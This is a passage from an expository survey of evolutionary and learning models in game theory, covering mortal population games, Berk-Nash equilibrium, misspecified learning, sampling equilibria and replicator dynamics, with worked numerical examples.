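Vanessa Kosoy proposed a related model, the mortal population game, while looking for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Each role has a very large population. In every round, players meet at random, regardless of age, to play a game, and each remembers the full outcome of their own match. Each player then dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with no memories replaces anyone who dies. Payoffs add up over a player's life, so the risk of death works like a discount factor. Everyone in a role follows the same policy, a rule for choosing a strategy, possibly at random, based on the player's past matches.

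The state of the model is the distribution of histories in each population. A forum post written in Kosoy's research group proves that some state reproduces itself exactly from one round to the next. The proof has three main steps:

1. In such a state, the share of people who have played t matches must be (1 − γ)γᵗ. Any other age distribution approaches this one, and its distance from it shrinks by a factor of γ each round. The proof therefore considers only populations with these ages.
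2. The set of such populations is convex, because any mixture of two of them has the same ages. It is also compact, which means roughly that a sequence of them cannot escape toward endlessly long histories.
3. A small change in the populations changes the next round's populations only slightly. Schauder's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

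At a fixed point, the distribution of opponents' play is the same in every round, so a survivor sees a series of independent draws from it, even though each opponent is still learning. If the policy learns to best-reply to such a series, the fixed points approach Nash equilibria as γ approaches 1, because nearly everyone is then old enough to play close to a best reply. A very simple policy is enough, such as expecting the next match to resemble a randomly chosen past one.

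In the coordination game, suppose newcomers choose A or B at random and everyone else chooses whichever their past opponents used more often. With γ at 0.99, one person in a hundred is a newcomer. At one fixed point, about 0.5 per cent of the population plays B, and almost all of them are newcomers. This share approaches zero as players live longer, and the fixed point approaches the equilibrium in which everyone plays A.

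The argument requires a slightly stronger assumption than the post states. Opponents' play at a fixed point changes with γ, so players following the policy must learn fast enough against every possible distribution, not just eventually against each one. Counting past moves is enough when players see their opponents' full strategies. If they see only the moves made, as in the Out–In game, a player who has always chosen Out has no past match that shows what In would lead to. The policy must then include enough experimentation, which patience provides in the steady-state models.

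The post leaves four questions open:

- Do populations near a fixed point move toward it?
- Do populations reach a fixed point from every starting state, or from almost every one?
- Does every Nash equilibrium correspond to a fixed point?
- Do stricter kinds of equilibrium have a counterpart in the way these populations change?

Kosoy expected that, if the learners start with suitable beliefs, populations would settle in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because each side can learn to secure the best payoff it can guarantee. These games include rock-paper-scissors, where populations in evolutionary models may cycle forever.

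For many types of learners, some Nash equilibria have no fixed point near them. In the earlier game that pays 2 each if both players choose S₁ and 1 each otherwise, everyone choosing S₂ is an equilibrium. But a Bayesian learner who starts out thinking that some opponents might choose S₁ never becomes completely sure that none will, so S₁ always looks slightly better. A population of such learners therefore has no fixed point near the equilibrium where everyone chooses S₂.

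### Players whose model of the game is wrong

In the work described so far, everyone considers the truth possible. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study people who learn with a model of the game that excludes the truth. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their belief, which puts all its weight on the versions of their model that best fit what they see.

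Let w be what a person knows and does in a match, and P(w) how often that combination occurs. Let Q(y|w) be the true probability of the result y, and Q_θ(y|w) its probability in version θ of the person's model. The best-fitting versions minimize

Σ P(w) Σ Q(y|w) log[Q(y|w)/Q_θ(y|w)],

where the sums run over w and y. This quantity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The weights P(w) depend on the person's own strategy, so beliefs and behaviour have to be worked out together.

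An example in Fudenberg and Levine's review is easy to restate. Population 2 plays A on dry days, which are two thirds of all days, and B on wet days, and its members don't care whether they match. People in population 1 get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. They see the weather but are convinced that it has no effect on how others play. Their model allows only a single probability p of meeting A, whatever the weather, and its divergence from the truth is

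(2/3)log(1/p) + (1/3)log(1/(1 − p)).

This is smallest when p is 2/3. They therefore play A every day and average 2/3, although they could earn 1 by following the weather.

More experience or experiments would not help them, because they already see everything they need to know but their models leave out the connection between the weather and their opponents' play. The Out-players in the earlier example, by contrast, would learn the truth from a single match. When people's models include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the evidence they see is enough to identify the truth, and a self-confirming equilibrium if the evidence leaves several possibilities open.

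Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people learn in this way and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their main analysis follows a fixed group of players, but they also discuss large populations. When people meet at random and see only their own matches, those who use different strategies may see different evidence. Two people with the same wrong model can then settle on different best-fitting beliefs, much as people in the 60–40 state believe different things about population 2.

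### Wrong models that survive selection

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2025) shows that people with a wrong model do not necessarily do worse than others and eventually disappear. In its framework, members of two groups with different models meet at random, within and across groups, and everyone can tell which group their opponent belongs to. People fit their model to the evidence and best-reply to the resulting beliefs. The group with the higher actual payoff grows.

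A model that would do well against a correctly informed population resembles an illusion of control, in that its users think results depend only on their own strategy. The two firms with a cost of 3 per unit and a price of 15 minus total output earn 16 each at the Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that a firm with the illusion faces an informed firm that knows the first firm's output in advance and replies optimally. If the first firm produces q units, its opponent produces (12 − q)/2. The first firm doesn't notice this reaction, but the profits it observes reflect it, so the firm learns that 6 units bring the highest profit. Its opponent then produces 3, and the first firm earns 18.

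While such firms are rare, they almost always meet informed firms, and they do better than informed firms do against each other. Yet their output fails the no-gain test, because with the opponent's output fixed at 3, a firm could raise its profit to 20.25 by producing 4.5 units. Selection can therefore take a population away from Nash equilibrium, since a firm's success under selection depends partly on how opponents react to its behaviour, while the test holds the opponent's output fixed.

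A fixed false belief can have the same advantage if the same kind of commitment helps in every game people might face. For cases where the best commitment varies from game to game, He and Libgober give conditions under which a wrong model can displace the correct one only if it still leaves people something to learn from the evidence.

A wrong model's success can also depend on how common it is. He and Libgober describe pairs of models, A and B, for which A's users do better against every kind of opponent when nearly everyone uses A, but B's users do better on average when nearly everyone uses B. This can happen because B's users learn from their matches with one another, and the beliefs they form when such matches are common may serve them better than the ones they form when nearly all their opponents use A. A wrong model that fails whenever a few people adopt it might therefore persist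 in a population where most people already have it. He and Libgober also find that correct reasoning can coexist with reasoning that assumes opponents behave the same way across different situations, and that the share of people using each depends on the game's payoffs.

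## Beliefs formed from a few observations

People with the right model of the game can still make mistakes if they stop gathering evidence too early. Someone new to a town might drive each route to work once or twice and settle on whichever was faster, even if a baseball game blocked the better road when she tried it. She then becomes part of the traffic that the next newcomer samples. In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) used this example to introduce a procedure now known as payoff sampling. A newcomer tries each of her strategies k times, against new opponents each time, and permanently adopts the one with the highest average payoff.

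*Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2003) describes action sampling, in which each person observes what k random members of the population do, assumes that everyone else behaves in the same proportions, and chooses a best reply. An action sampler has to know the payoff table, whereas a payoff sampler needs only a list of her own strategies and may not even realise that she is playing a game.

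The same equilibrium condition applies to both procedures. Let w_s(x) be the probability that a newcomer adopts strategy s when the population state is x. The population is at a sampling equilibrium if w_s(x) = x_s for every s, so that newcomers use each strategy as often as the people they replace. Osborne and Rubinstein call a sampling equilibrium under payoff sampling an S(k)-equilibrium. Every finite symmetric game has at least one sampling equilibrium under each procedure. The populations are infinite, so the k observations are independent draws.

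### Sampling what opponents do

Suppose that in a coordination game matching on A pays 2, matching on B pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. A is a best reply once at least a third of opponents play it, and there is a mixed Nash equilibrium in which exactly a third do. Now let each newcomer observe two people. If she sees even one A, she concludes that at least half the population plays A, and chooses A herself. When the share playing A is x, this happens with probability

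1 − (1 − x)² = x + x(1 − x),

which is greater than x whenever both strategies are in use. At the mixed Nash equilibrium, five ninths of newcomers choose A, so the population does not stay there.

The population moves to A from any start at which somebody plays A. If each generation replaces the last all at once, the share playing B is squared each time, so it falls from 99 per cent to below 1 per cent in nine generations. The early A-players are making a mistake, because B earns far more while A is rare, but enough newcomers make the same mistake that A becomes the better choice.

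A newcomer who sees only one person copies that person, so every state is stationary, including those that are not Nash equilibria. With samples of four, the population moves to A if more than about 23 per cent play A at the start and to B if fewer do. With samples of ten the threshold is about 27 per cent, and it approaches one third as samples grow.

*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023) proved that if everyone has the same sample size, greater than one, a two-strategy coordination game has at most one stationary state where both strategies are used, and that this state is unstable. In the example, a newcomer to a population of mostly A-players chooses B only if she sees at least two B's, which is much less likely than seeing one. If only a few people play B, the strategy therefore dies out, so the state in which everyone plays A is stable.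 The nearest other stationary state cannot also be stable, because between any two stable states there is another stationary state, where the population switches from moving toward one to moving toward the other.

A mixture of sample sizes can make miscoordination stable. Suppose 55 per cent of newcomers observe two people and the other 45 per cent know the exact share of the population playing A, x. While x is below one third, the informed newcomers all choose B, so the share of newcomers choosing A is 0.55x(2 − x). This equals x when x is 0.18. A gains users below that level and loses them between 0.18 and one third, so the population settles with 18 per cent playing A. About 30 per cent of pairs then mismatch. A-players earn 0.36 on average but would earn 0.82 by playing B, so this stable state is not a Nash equilibrium.

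Action sampling can also give a single prediction where there are too many Nash equilibria. In a large election, a single vote matters only if the leading candidates are nearly tied, so almost any result can be a Nash equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein consider voters who each ask two others how they will vote. Supporters of the left candidate switch to the centre if they hear one vote for the centre and one for the right, and supporters of the right switch if they hear one for the centre and one for the left. If 40 per cent of voters favour the left, 40 per cent the right and 20 per cent the centre, there is one sampling equilibrium, in which nearly a quarter of each wing votes for the centre and the centre wins with 39 per cent. If the wings are equally strong, the centre gets more votes than either whenever its own supporters are more than a seventh of the electorate.

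### Hawk-dove with unequal samples

In hawk-dove with a separate population for each role, two players coordinate when one plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The results on coordination games therefore apply, and differences in players' sample sizes can keep the populations away from both conventions.

Suppose an injury lowers a player's payoff by 12 instead of 4, so that two Hawks average −5 each and the mixed Nash equilibrium has a sixth of each population playing Hawk. Suppose also that half the newcomers in each population observe one opponent and half observe five. Initially, owners fight and intruders yield, except for a tiny share ε of intruders who play Hawk. Injuries are so severe that a new owner plays Dove if he sees even one Hawk. This happens with probability ε for owners with one observation and about 5ε for those with five, so about 3ε of new owners play Dove. Among new intruders,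 only those with one observation will fight after seeing a Dove, because those with five will almost certainly have seen four Hawks as well. About 1.5ε of new intruders therefore play Hawk. This is half again as many as the original share, and the convention breaks down.

From almost every starting point, both populations move to a state with 37 per cent Hawks. Two Hawks then meet in about 13 per cent of matches, compared with 3 per cent at the mixed Nash equilibrium. A Hawk earns −0.57 on average but would earn 0.63 as a Dove.

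Both sample sizes are necessary here. If everyone observed five opponents, no new intruder would fight after seeing only one Dove. If everyone observed one, exceptions would be copied back and forth without becoming more common.

Arigapudi and colleagues describe the conditions for this kind of convergence as relatively narrow, because the payoffs must also favour one strategy strongly. A weaker form of stability does not require anyone to observe only one opponent. In their example with even more lopsided payoffs, half of each population observes three opponents and half observes 1,000, and there is a stable state in which 65 per cent of pairs fail to coordinate. The conventions are stable too, so the outcome depends on where the populations start. In their earlier hawk-dove paper, Arigapudi and colleagues found that a small minority with small samples can sometimes be enough for a stable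 mixed state, even when most people observe the opposing population perfectly. Arigapudi and Heller (2025) report in *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* that payoff sampling also often leads populations away from the conventions.

### Trying each strategy a few times

The two procedures differ most in the prisoner's dilemma. An action sampler never cooperates, because defecting is the best reply to any sample. A payoff sampler may cooperate, because she tests cooperating and defecting against different people and may meet more cooperators when she cooperates.

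Suppose helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other player b. A newcomer tries each strategy k times. If j of her opponents help while she is helping, and j′ help while she is defecting, her total payoffs are jb − k and j′b. Helping looks better when

(j − j′)b > k.

If b is greater than k, a newcomer chooses to help whenever she met more helpers during her helping trials than during her defecting trials. When only a small share p of the population helps, the probability of this is about kp, the chance of meeting one helper in the k helping trials. If k is at least two, kp is greater than p, so helping spreads. But it cannot reach half the population. The two sets of trials are equally likely to contain more helpers, and sometimes they tie, so fewer than half of newcomers choose to help.

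Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, proved that there is exactly one stable state between these limits, and that the population reaches it from any start at which people use both strategies. The share who help is always between 28 and 50 per cent:

| Trials of each strategy | Benefit b must exceed | Share who help |
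|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 28.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 33.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 41.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 47.2% |

If newcomers try each strategy once, helping looks better only to those who meet a helper while helping and a defector while defecting. That has probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, the current share of helpers, so helping dies out. It also dies out if people make too many trials for the size of the benefit. In the earlier donation game, where the benefit b is 3, 28 per cent of people help when newcomers try each strategy twice. With four trials of each, a newcomer must meet at least two more helpers while helping than while defecting for helping to look better, which is so unlikely that everyone ends up defecting.

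In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting on a helper can differ from the loss from helping a defector. Arigapudi and colleagues show that when players try each action two or three times, whether helping survives depends on the loss. A large gain from defecting only slightly reduces the share of players who help, to no lower than 24 per cent.

When players have more than two strategies, even one trial of each can sustain behaviour that is never a best reply. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, two people each own two books, value their own at 1 each and the other person's at 3 each, and decide how many to give the other without a promise of return. Keeping both is always best, yet in one S(1)-equilibrium 52 per cent of people give nothing, 28 per cent give one book and 20 per cent give both.

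### When popular strategies supply more evidence

A payoff sampler tests every strategy equally often. This suits deliberate experiments, but someone who chooses a hotel by asking friends will hear more about popular hotels. Danenberg and Spiegler (2023), in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, assume that a person has a total of n observations, and that each strategy's share of them equals the share of people in the population who play it. She chooses the strategy with the highest average payoff and ignores how few observations that average may be based on.

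Consider two hotels, one better by t standard deviations of a single visit. If a share q of guests choose the better hotel, a newcomer hears about nq visits to it and n(1 − q) visits to the other. When errors are normally distributed, the equilibrium condition is

q = Φ(t√(nq(1 − q))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As the worse hotel loses guests, people have less evidence about it and misjudge it more often, which wins some guests back. With t = 1 and 30 observations, 92.5 per cent choose the better hotel, compared with 99.7 per cent if the observations were split evenly. With 100 observations, about 3.4 per cent still choose the worse one, while an even split would reduce this to less than one in a million.

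If the payoff difference is small enough for everyone, dividing the population into narrower groups of similar people who learn only from one another lowers the overall share choosing the better option. Those with the strongest reason to prefer the better option then hear even less about the alternative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of sampling keeps helping from disappearing. As defection becomes more common, opponents' behaviour varies less, which makes payoffs easier to estimate, but there are fewer observations of helping. In Danenberg and Spiegler's formulas, these effects cancel exactly. If helping costs a fraction c of the benefit it gives, the share who help is 1 − Φ(c√n), which is positive for every n. In the donation game c is one third, so 36 observations leave 2.3 per cent helping. If players instead tried each strategy 18 times, nobody would help.

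The exact figure deserves some caution, because 2.3 per cent of 36 is less than one observation. The normal distribution allows fractions of an observation, but a real person with no evidence about helping would need some other way to judge it.

### Small samples and imperfect choice

People may also respond imprecisely to the evidence they have. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) combines action sampling with logit choice, a standard model in which people are more likely to choose better strategies but might choose any of them. A person observes k opponents, calculates the payoff U_s that each strategy s would earn against that sample, and chooses s with probability proportional to exp(U_s/η), where η measures how noisy the choice is. A sampling logit equilibrium is a state that stays the same when everyone chooses this way.

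Sampling errors do not cancel out across the population. In the coordination game where matching on A yields 2 and matching on B yields 1, suppose a fifth of the population plays A. A then yields 0.4 on average and B yields 0.8. With η at 0.25, a fully informed person chooses A with probability 17 per cent. If people instead observe ten opponents each, someone who sees four A's chooses A with probability 69 per cent, and someone who sees none does so with probability 2 per cent. Both samples differ from the expected two A's by two, but the first raises the probability by 52 points and the second lowers it by only 15. Averaged over all possible samples, 24 per cent choose A.

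Osawa calls this effect the variance premium. It favours strategies whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the others, and with two strategies and random pairwise matching it always favours the worse one.

A separate curvature premium arises when payoffs do not change linearly with the share of people using each strategy. Suppose the delay on a road is twice the square of its share of traffic. If half of drivers use it, the delay is 0.5. Drivers whose samples suggest 40 or 60 per cent estimate delays of 0.32 and 0.72, which average 0.52. Sampling makes the road look slower on average than it is, so too many drivers avoid it. Random pairwise matching produces no curvature premium, because each strategy's expected payoff changes linearly with opponents' shares. The premium also depends on how people estimate payoffs, since someone who averaged the delays she had experienced would not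 make this error.

Osawa shows that, for large samples, a sampling logit equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game with these premiums added to the payoffs. The required sample size depends on η. When η is 0.1, hundreds of observations may be needed before the approximation is accurate for every population state.

Small samples can also remove equilibria. If each person in the coordination game observes two opponents, there is only one sampling logit equilibrium, and it approaches everyone playing A as η shrinks. Without noise, everyone playing B is also stationary, because no newcomer can observe anyone playing A.

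### What larger samples do

Osborne and Rubinstein proved that if a sequence of S(k)-equilibria approaches some state as k grows, that state is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy still in use would earn less than an alternative, and with enough trials almost nobody would choose the worse strategy. If the game has only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, the S(k)-equilibria must approach it. The same argument works for action sampling.

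Not every Nash equilibrium is a limit as k grows. When every payoff is 1, every state is a Nash equilibrium, but payoff samplers who break ties evenly use each strategy equally often at any k. A pure equilibrium can be a limit only if its strategy is the sole best reply to some mixture of opponents' play. This rules out the state where everyone chooses S₂ in the earlier game, which pays two people more if both choose S₁.

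Behaviour can approach Nash equilibrium slowly as samples grow. In a single hawk-dove population with an injury cost of 12, action samplers settle at 50 per cent Hawks if they observe one person, 25 per cent if they observe five, and 20 per cent if they observe 100. The Nash share is 17 per cent. Larger samples may also not be enough if only some people have them. In the coordination example, 45 per cent of newcomers know the exact state, but the others' samples of two keep the population away from Nash equilibrium. With logit choice, larger samples lead only to a logit equilibrium unless the noise in people's choices also disappears.

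Osborne and Rubinstein noticed that everyone can be worse off when everyone collects a larger sample. In the donation game, the average payoff is 0.56 when everyone tries each strategy twice and 0 when everyone tries each four times.

### Whether people rely on so little

There are good reasons to expect small samples in some populations. Arigapudi and colleagues point to housing markets, where first-time buyers keep arriving and meet experienced investors. Reliable data may be expensive for the newcomers, and estate agents have reasons to mislead them. Many people also expect a few cases to represent the whole population accurately, a belief Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the law of small numbers, so they see little reason to collect more. Danenberg and Spiegler cite laboratory experiments and studies of online ratings in which people took averages at face value and gave too little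 weight to the number of observations. Trying a bad strategy also lowers a player's payoff, which is one reason Arigapudi and colleagues expect two or three trials in a typical experiment. Their predicted rates of helping are broadly in line with laboratory results.

But the mistakes can lower payoffs enough to notice. In the coordination game with mixed samples, a newcomer who observes two people earns about 0.15 less per match than an informed one, so anyone who expects to play often has good reason to observe more people.

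Payoff samplers would also have to ignore the payoffs they get after choosing a strategy. With two trials of each strategy in the donation game, a person adopts helping only if it earned her at least 0.5 per match in the trials, but afterwards it earns her −0.15 on average. Her experience contradicts her belief, so the state is not even a self-confirming equilibrium. It can last only if people leave before they learn this or never reconsider their choice.

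The predictions also depend on details that an analyst can seldom observe. The share of helpers is zero with one trial, 28 per cent with two, and zero again with four. Under payoff sampling, even listing the same strategy twice can change the result, because the duplicate gets its own trials and so another chance of a lucky result. Duplicates do not affect Nash equilibrium in this way, because splitting a strategy into identical copies does not change what it earns. Samples may not be random either, and Osborne and Rubinstein accept that voters mostly hear from people who share their views.

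The assumption that people rely on small samples is most plausible when they choose only once or twice in a lifetime, as many house buyers do. When people play the same game every day, an analyst who suspects sampling errors can compare newcomers with experienced players. If people who have played hundreds of matches use an inferior strategy as often as newcomers do, a few unlucky observations at the start are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

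## Whether the population returns after a disturbance

A population at a sampling equilibrium keeps the same shares even though some of its members would gain by switching. Constant shares therefore don't prove that people are content with their strategies, and neither constant shares nor contented people guarantee that a population would recover from a shock. Someone who calls a pattern of play stable may mean any of three things:

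- Nobody would gain by switching. The state is then a Nash equilibrium.
- The shares stay constant. The state is then stationary, although individuals may still change strategy as long as equally many take up and give up each one.
- The shares return to their old values after any small shock. The state is then asymptotically stable.

An analyst can check for a Nash equilibrium with only the payoffs and the current shares. The other two properties also depend on how people change their strategies. In a single very large population whose members copy others who earn more, some states have all three properties and others do not:

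| State | Nobody would gain by switching | Shares stay constant | Shares return after a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove, half Hawks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination game, half A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hawk-dove, all Doves | No | Yes | No |

### When constant shares imply an equilibrium

Nash's argument assumed that the share of people using each strategy stays constant and that people know what each of their strategies earns. At the 1994 Nobel seminar, printed by Kuhn and colleagues, Weibull derived similar conclusions from weaker assumptions about how people switch strategies. In his model, each role has its own infinite population, and people review their strategies at random times. Because the populations are infinite, chance averages out, and the shares change smoothly at rates that depend on the current state.

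Suppose people can take up strategies that nobody currently uses. Weibull assumes only that whenever some strategy earns more than its population's average, at least one such strategy gains users. Every stationary state is then a Nash equilibrium. If a state is not an equilibrium, some people in at least one population use a strategy that earns less than the best one available to them. That population's average payoff is therefore below the best payoff, so at least one strategy earns more than the average. One such strategy gains users, so the state is not stationary.

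People don't have to find the best strategy or know the payoffs in other roles. The result also holds if they respond to remembered payoffs instead of current ones, as long as their memories keep adjusting to current payoffs, because the two match in a stationary state.

But the result fails if people only copy strategies they see others using. Suppose every owner and every intruder in hawk-dove plays Dove. Anyone could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by playing Hawk, but there is no Hawk to copy, so everyone keeps playing Dove. For the same reason, any state in which each population uses just one strategy is stationary under pure imitation.

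Weibull found three conditions under which a state must be an equilibrium even if people only imitate. He assumes that whenever any strategies, used or unused, earn more than average, at least one of them has a positive growth rate. A strategy's growth rate is the proportional rate at which its share changes. For an unused strategy, it is the rate at which a tiny group of users would multiply.

- A stationary state is an equilibrium if every strategy is in use. Otherwise some above-average strategy would have a positive growth rate, and because it already has users, its share would rise.
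- A state is an equilibrium if it is dynamically stable, meaning that the population stays close to it after any small enough shock. Otherwise some above-average strategy would have a positive growth rate. If it had users, the shares would not be constant. If it had none, a shock could introduce a few, and they would multiply until the population had moved some distance away.
- A state is an equilibrium if the population approaches it from a start at which every strategy is in use. Imitation can make a strategy rare, but it never removes the last users in finite time. If the state were not an equilibrium, some above-average strategy would keep multiplying as the population came close, so the shares could not settle there.

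Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, had already proved similar results for a broad class of processes in which strategies that earn more grow relative to those that earn less. Under such processes, all Nash equilibria are stationary and all asymptotically stable states are Nash equilibria.

Recovery from a shock is better evidence of equilibrium than constant shares are, but only if the shock introduced strategies that nobody normally uses. For example, a population of Doves that has never met a Hawk can have constant shares without being in equilibrium.

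### The replicator equation

The best-known model of imitation can be built from a simple rule. Each person occasionally looks at a random member of their own population and, if that person's strategy earns more than theirs, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

Let x_s be the share using strategy s, u(s,x) what s earns, and ū(x) the population's average payoff. A person who uses t looks at an s-user with probability x_s. If s earns more than t, people move from t to s at a rate proportional to x_t x_s[u(s,x) − u(t,x)]. If t earns more, the same expression is negative and people move the other way. Adding up the flows between s and every other strategy gives

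dx_s/dt = x_s Σ x_t[u(s,x) − u(t,x)] = x_s[u(s,x) − ū(x)],

where the sum runs over all strategies t. This is the replicator equation. A strategy's growth rate is the difference between its payoff and the average, and a strategy with no users stays that way.

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the same equation from a model of reproduction. If the number of s-users grows at a rate equal to their payoff, the whole population grows at a rate equal to the average payoff, so the share of s-users grows at a rate equal to their payoff minus the average.

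The equation leaves out chance. Sandholm cites a theorem by Thomas Kurtz that, over any fixed length of time, a large enough finite population will very probably stay close to the path given by such an equation. The result does not extend to infinite time. If every possible switch always has some chance of happening, a finite population eventually reaches every state, including those far from any equilibrium. Predictions that a population will return after a shock therefore apply over long periods but not indefinitely.

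### Hawk-dove in one population and in two

In a single population with Hawk share p, Hawk earns 2 − 3p and Dove earns 1 − p. Hawk therefore earns (1 − p)(1 − 2p) more than the average, and the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

The right side is positive when fewer than half the population play Hawk and negative when more than half do, so any population that starts with both strategies moves toward the even split. If one person in a thousand plays Hawk at first, Hawk's share passes 10 per cent after about 5 units of time and 40 per cent after about 9. Near the even split, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 units.

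With separate populations, let p be the share of Hawks among owners and q the share among intruders. Each side's payoffs now depend on the other side's behaviour:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

To find out what happens near the mixed equilibrium, write p = ½ + a and q = ½ + b, where a and b are small. The equations are then approximately da/dt = −b/2 and db/dt = −a/2. Adding and subtracting them gives

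d(a + b)/dt = −(a + b)/2 and d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)/2.

If a shock raises the Hawk share to 51 per cent among both owners and intruders, the two shares remain equal and both return to one half. If it raises the owners' share to 51 per cent and lowers the intruders' to 49, the gap between the shares doubles about every 1.4 units of time, until all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, a state that attracts from some directions and repels in others. Almost any shock creates some gap between the populations, so the equilibrium does not last.

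Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, point out that a single population behaves like two populations whose shares of Hawks are always equal. A disturbance can therefore only shift both shares by the same amount, and the population returns to equilibrium after such a shift.

Under the replicator equation, the side that starts with more Hawks ends up playing Hawk. Friedman finds the same in a version of the battle of the sexes, where the sex that is more insistent at the start eventually always gets its way. (He adds that this describes first dates rather than marriage, because the model assumes that partners are strangers.) But the result depends on how fast each side adjusts. Suppose 60 per cent of owners and 55 per cent of intruders play Hawk. Dove then has the higher payoff on both sides, so both shares fall. Whichever side drops below one half first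 will become the Doves, because Hawk then has the higher payoff for the other side. If owners revise their strategies much more often than intruders, they could drop below one half first, even though they started with more Hawks. If one side starts above one half and the other below, speed doesn't affect the outcome, because the first side gains by moving further towards Hawk and the second by moving further towards Dove.

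According to Arigapudi and colleagues, earlier research found that two hawk-dove populations reach one of the pure equilibria from almost any starting point. The populations may not do so if their members rely on small samples.

When people meet members of both populations, the outcome depends on κ, the share of matches between the populations. The distance a + b still shrinks as before, but the gap now changes according to

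d(a − b)/dt = −(1 − 2κ)(a − b)/2.

The gap closes if κ is less than one half and grows if κ is more than one half. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, proved that the mixed state attracts for κ up to one half, regardless of the value of the resource or the payoff lost to injury. Above one half, there can also be a stable state in which only one population specializes. Suppose an injury reduces a player's payoff by 12, so that Hawk does better than Dove only if fewer than a sixth of opponents are Hawks, and κ is 0.6. If nobody in one population plays Hawk and 41.7 per cent of the other do, members of the mixed population face one sixth Hawks and are indifferent between the two strategies. Members of the all-Dove population face 25 per cent Hawks, so they strictly prefer Dove. With this injury loss, both populations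 specialize completely only when κ is above five sixths. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the analysis to all symmetric two-strategy games.

### Equilibria that repel

In a single population playing the coordination game, A earns p and B earns 1 − p, where p is the share playing A. The replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is the hawk-dove equation with the sign reversed. The even split is an equilibrium, but the population leaves it after any shock. From 51 per cent playing A, it reaches 90 per cent in about 8 units of time.

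A population can also leave an equilibrium so slowly that it looks stable. In the game that pays 2 each if both people choose S₁ and 1 each otherwise, suppose everyone chooses S₂ and a shock moves 1 per cent to S₁. Those people earn 1.01 on average, compared with 1 for everyone else. After 50 units of time their share is still only about 2 per cent, and an analyst who stopped watching then might conclude that the equilibrium was stable. The share reaches 10 per cent after about 92 units and one half about 10 units later.

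### Populations that go round in circles

Some populations neither return to equilibrium nor settle anywhere else. Friedman gives an example with buyers, who can inspect goods or not, and sellers, who can be honest or cheat. Each cell shows the buyer's payoff and then the seller's:

| Buyer's strategy | Honest seller | Cheating seller |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Don't inspect | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

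If p is the share of buyers who inspect and q the share of sellers who are honest, the replicator equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The equations for buyers and sellers differ from the two-population hawk-dove equations by a single sign, but they produce quite different behaviour. When many sellers cheat, buyers start to inspect. Inspection makes honesty more profitable than cheating, so sellers become honest. Buyers then have no reason to inspect, and once they stop, cheating becomes more profitable again. At the only Nash equilibrium, half of the buyers inspect and half of the sellers are honest. A population that starts anywhere else, with all four strategies in use, circles this equilibrium forever because the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. If half of the buyers inspect and 80 per cent of sellers are honest at the start, both shares keep moving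 between 20 and 80 per cent.

Pooling data over time can conceal these cycles, though records sorted by date would reveal them. The odds that a buyer inspects, p/(1 − p), grow at the rate 1 − 2q. They return to their starting value after a full cycle, so q must average one half over the cycle, and by the same reasoning so must p. A similar calculation shows that each of the four pairings makes up a quarter of all matches over the cycle, as at the equilibrium. Data pooled over the whole cycle would therefore look like equilibrium data, even though, on average during that time, half of the people could have gained by switching.

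Small changes to the payoffs can stop the cycling. Friedman supposes that inspections tie up sellers' time, so each buyer who inspects makes inspection slightly less worthwhile for other buyers. Friedman also supposes that honesty becomes slightly less profitable for sellers as more of them are honest. With both changes, the populations spiral in to a mixed equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows a similar sensitivity within a single population. Let w be how much better a win is than a draw, l how much worse a loss is than a draw, and x_R, x_P and x_S the shares of the three strategies. The product x_R x_P x_S is largest when each share is one third, and zero when a strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation, the product's growth rate is

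(w − l)[1 − 3(x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R)].

The square bracket is zero at equal thirds and positive everywhere else. If the payoff gap between a win and a draw is larger than the gap between a draw and a loss, the product therefore rises until the population reaches equal thirds. If the gaps are equal, as when a win is worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, the product stays constant and the population circles forever. If the first gap is smaller, the population spirals outward, with nearly everyone playing Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, and each spell lasting longer than the one before. Equal thirds is the only Nash equilibrium in all three versions, which Sandholm calls good, standard and bad rock-paper-scissors.

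### Invasion tests and actual recovery

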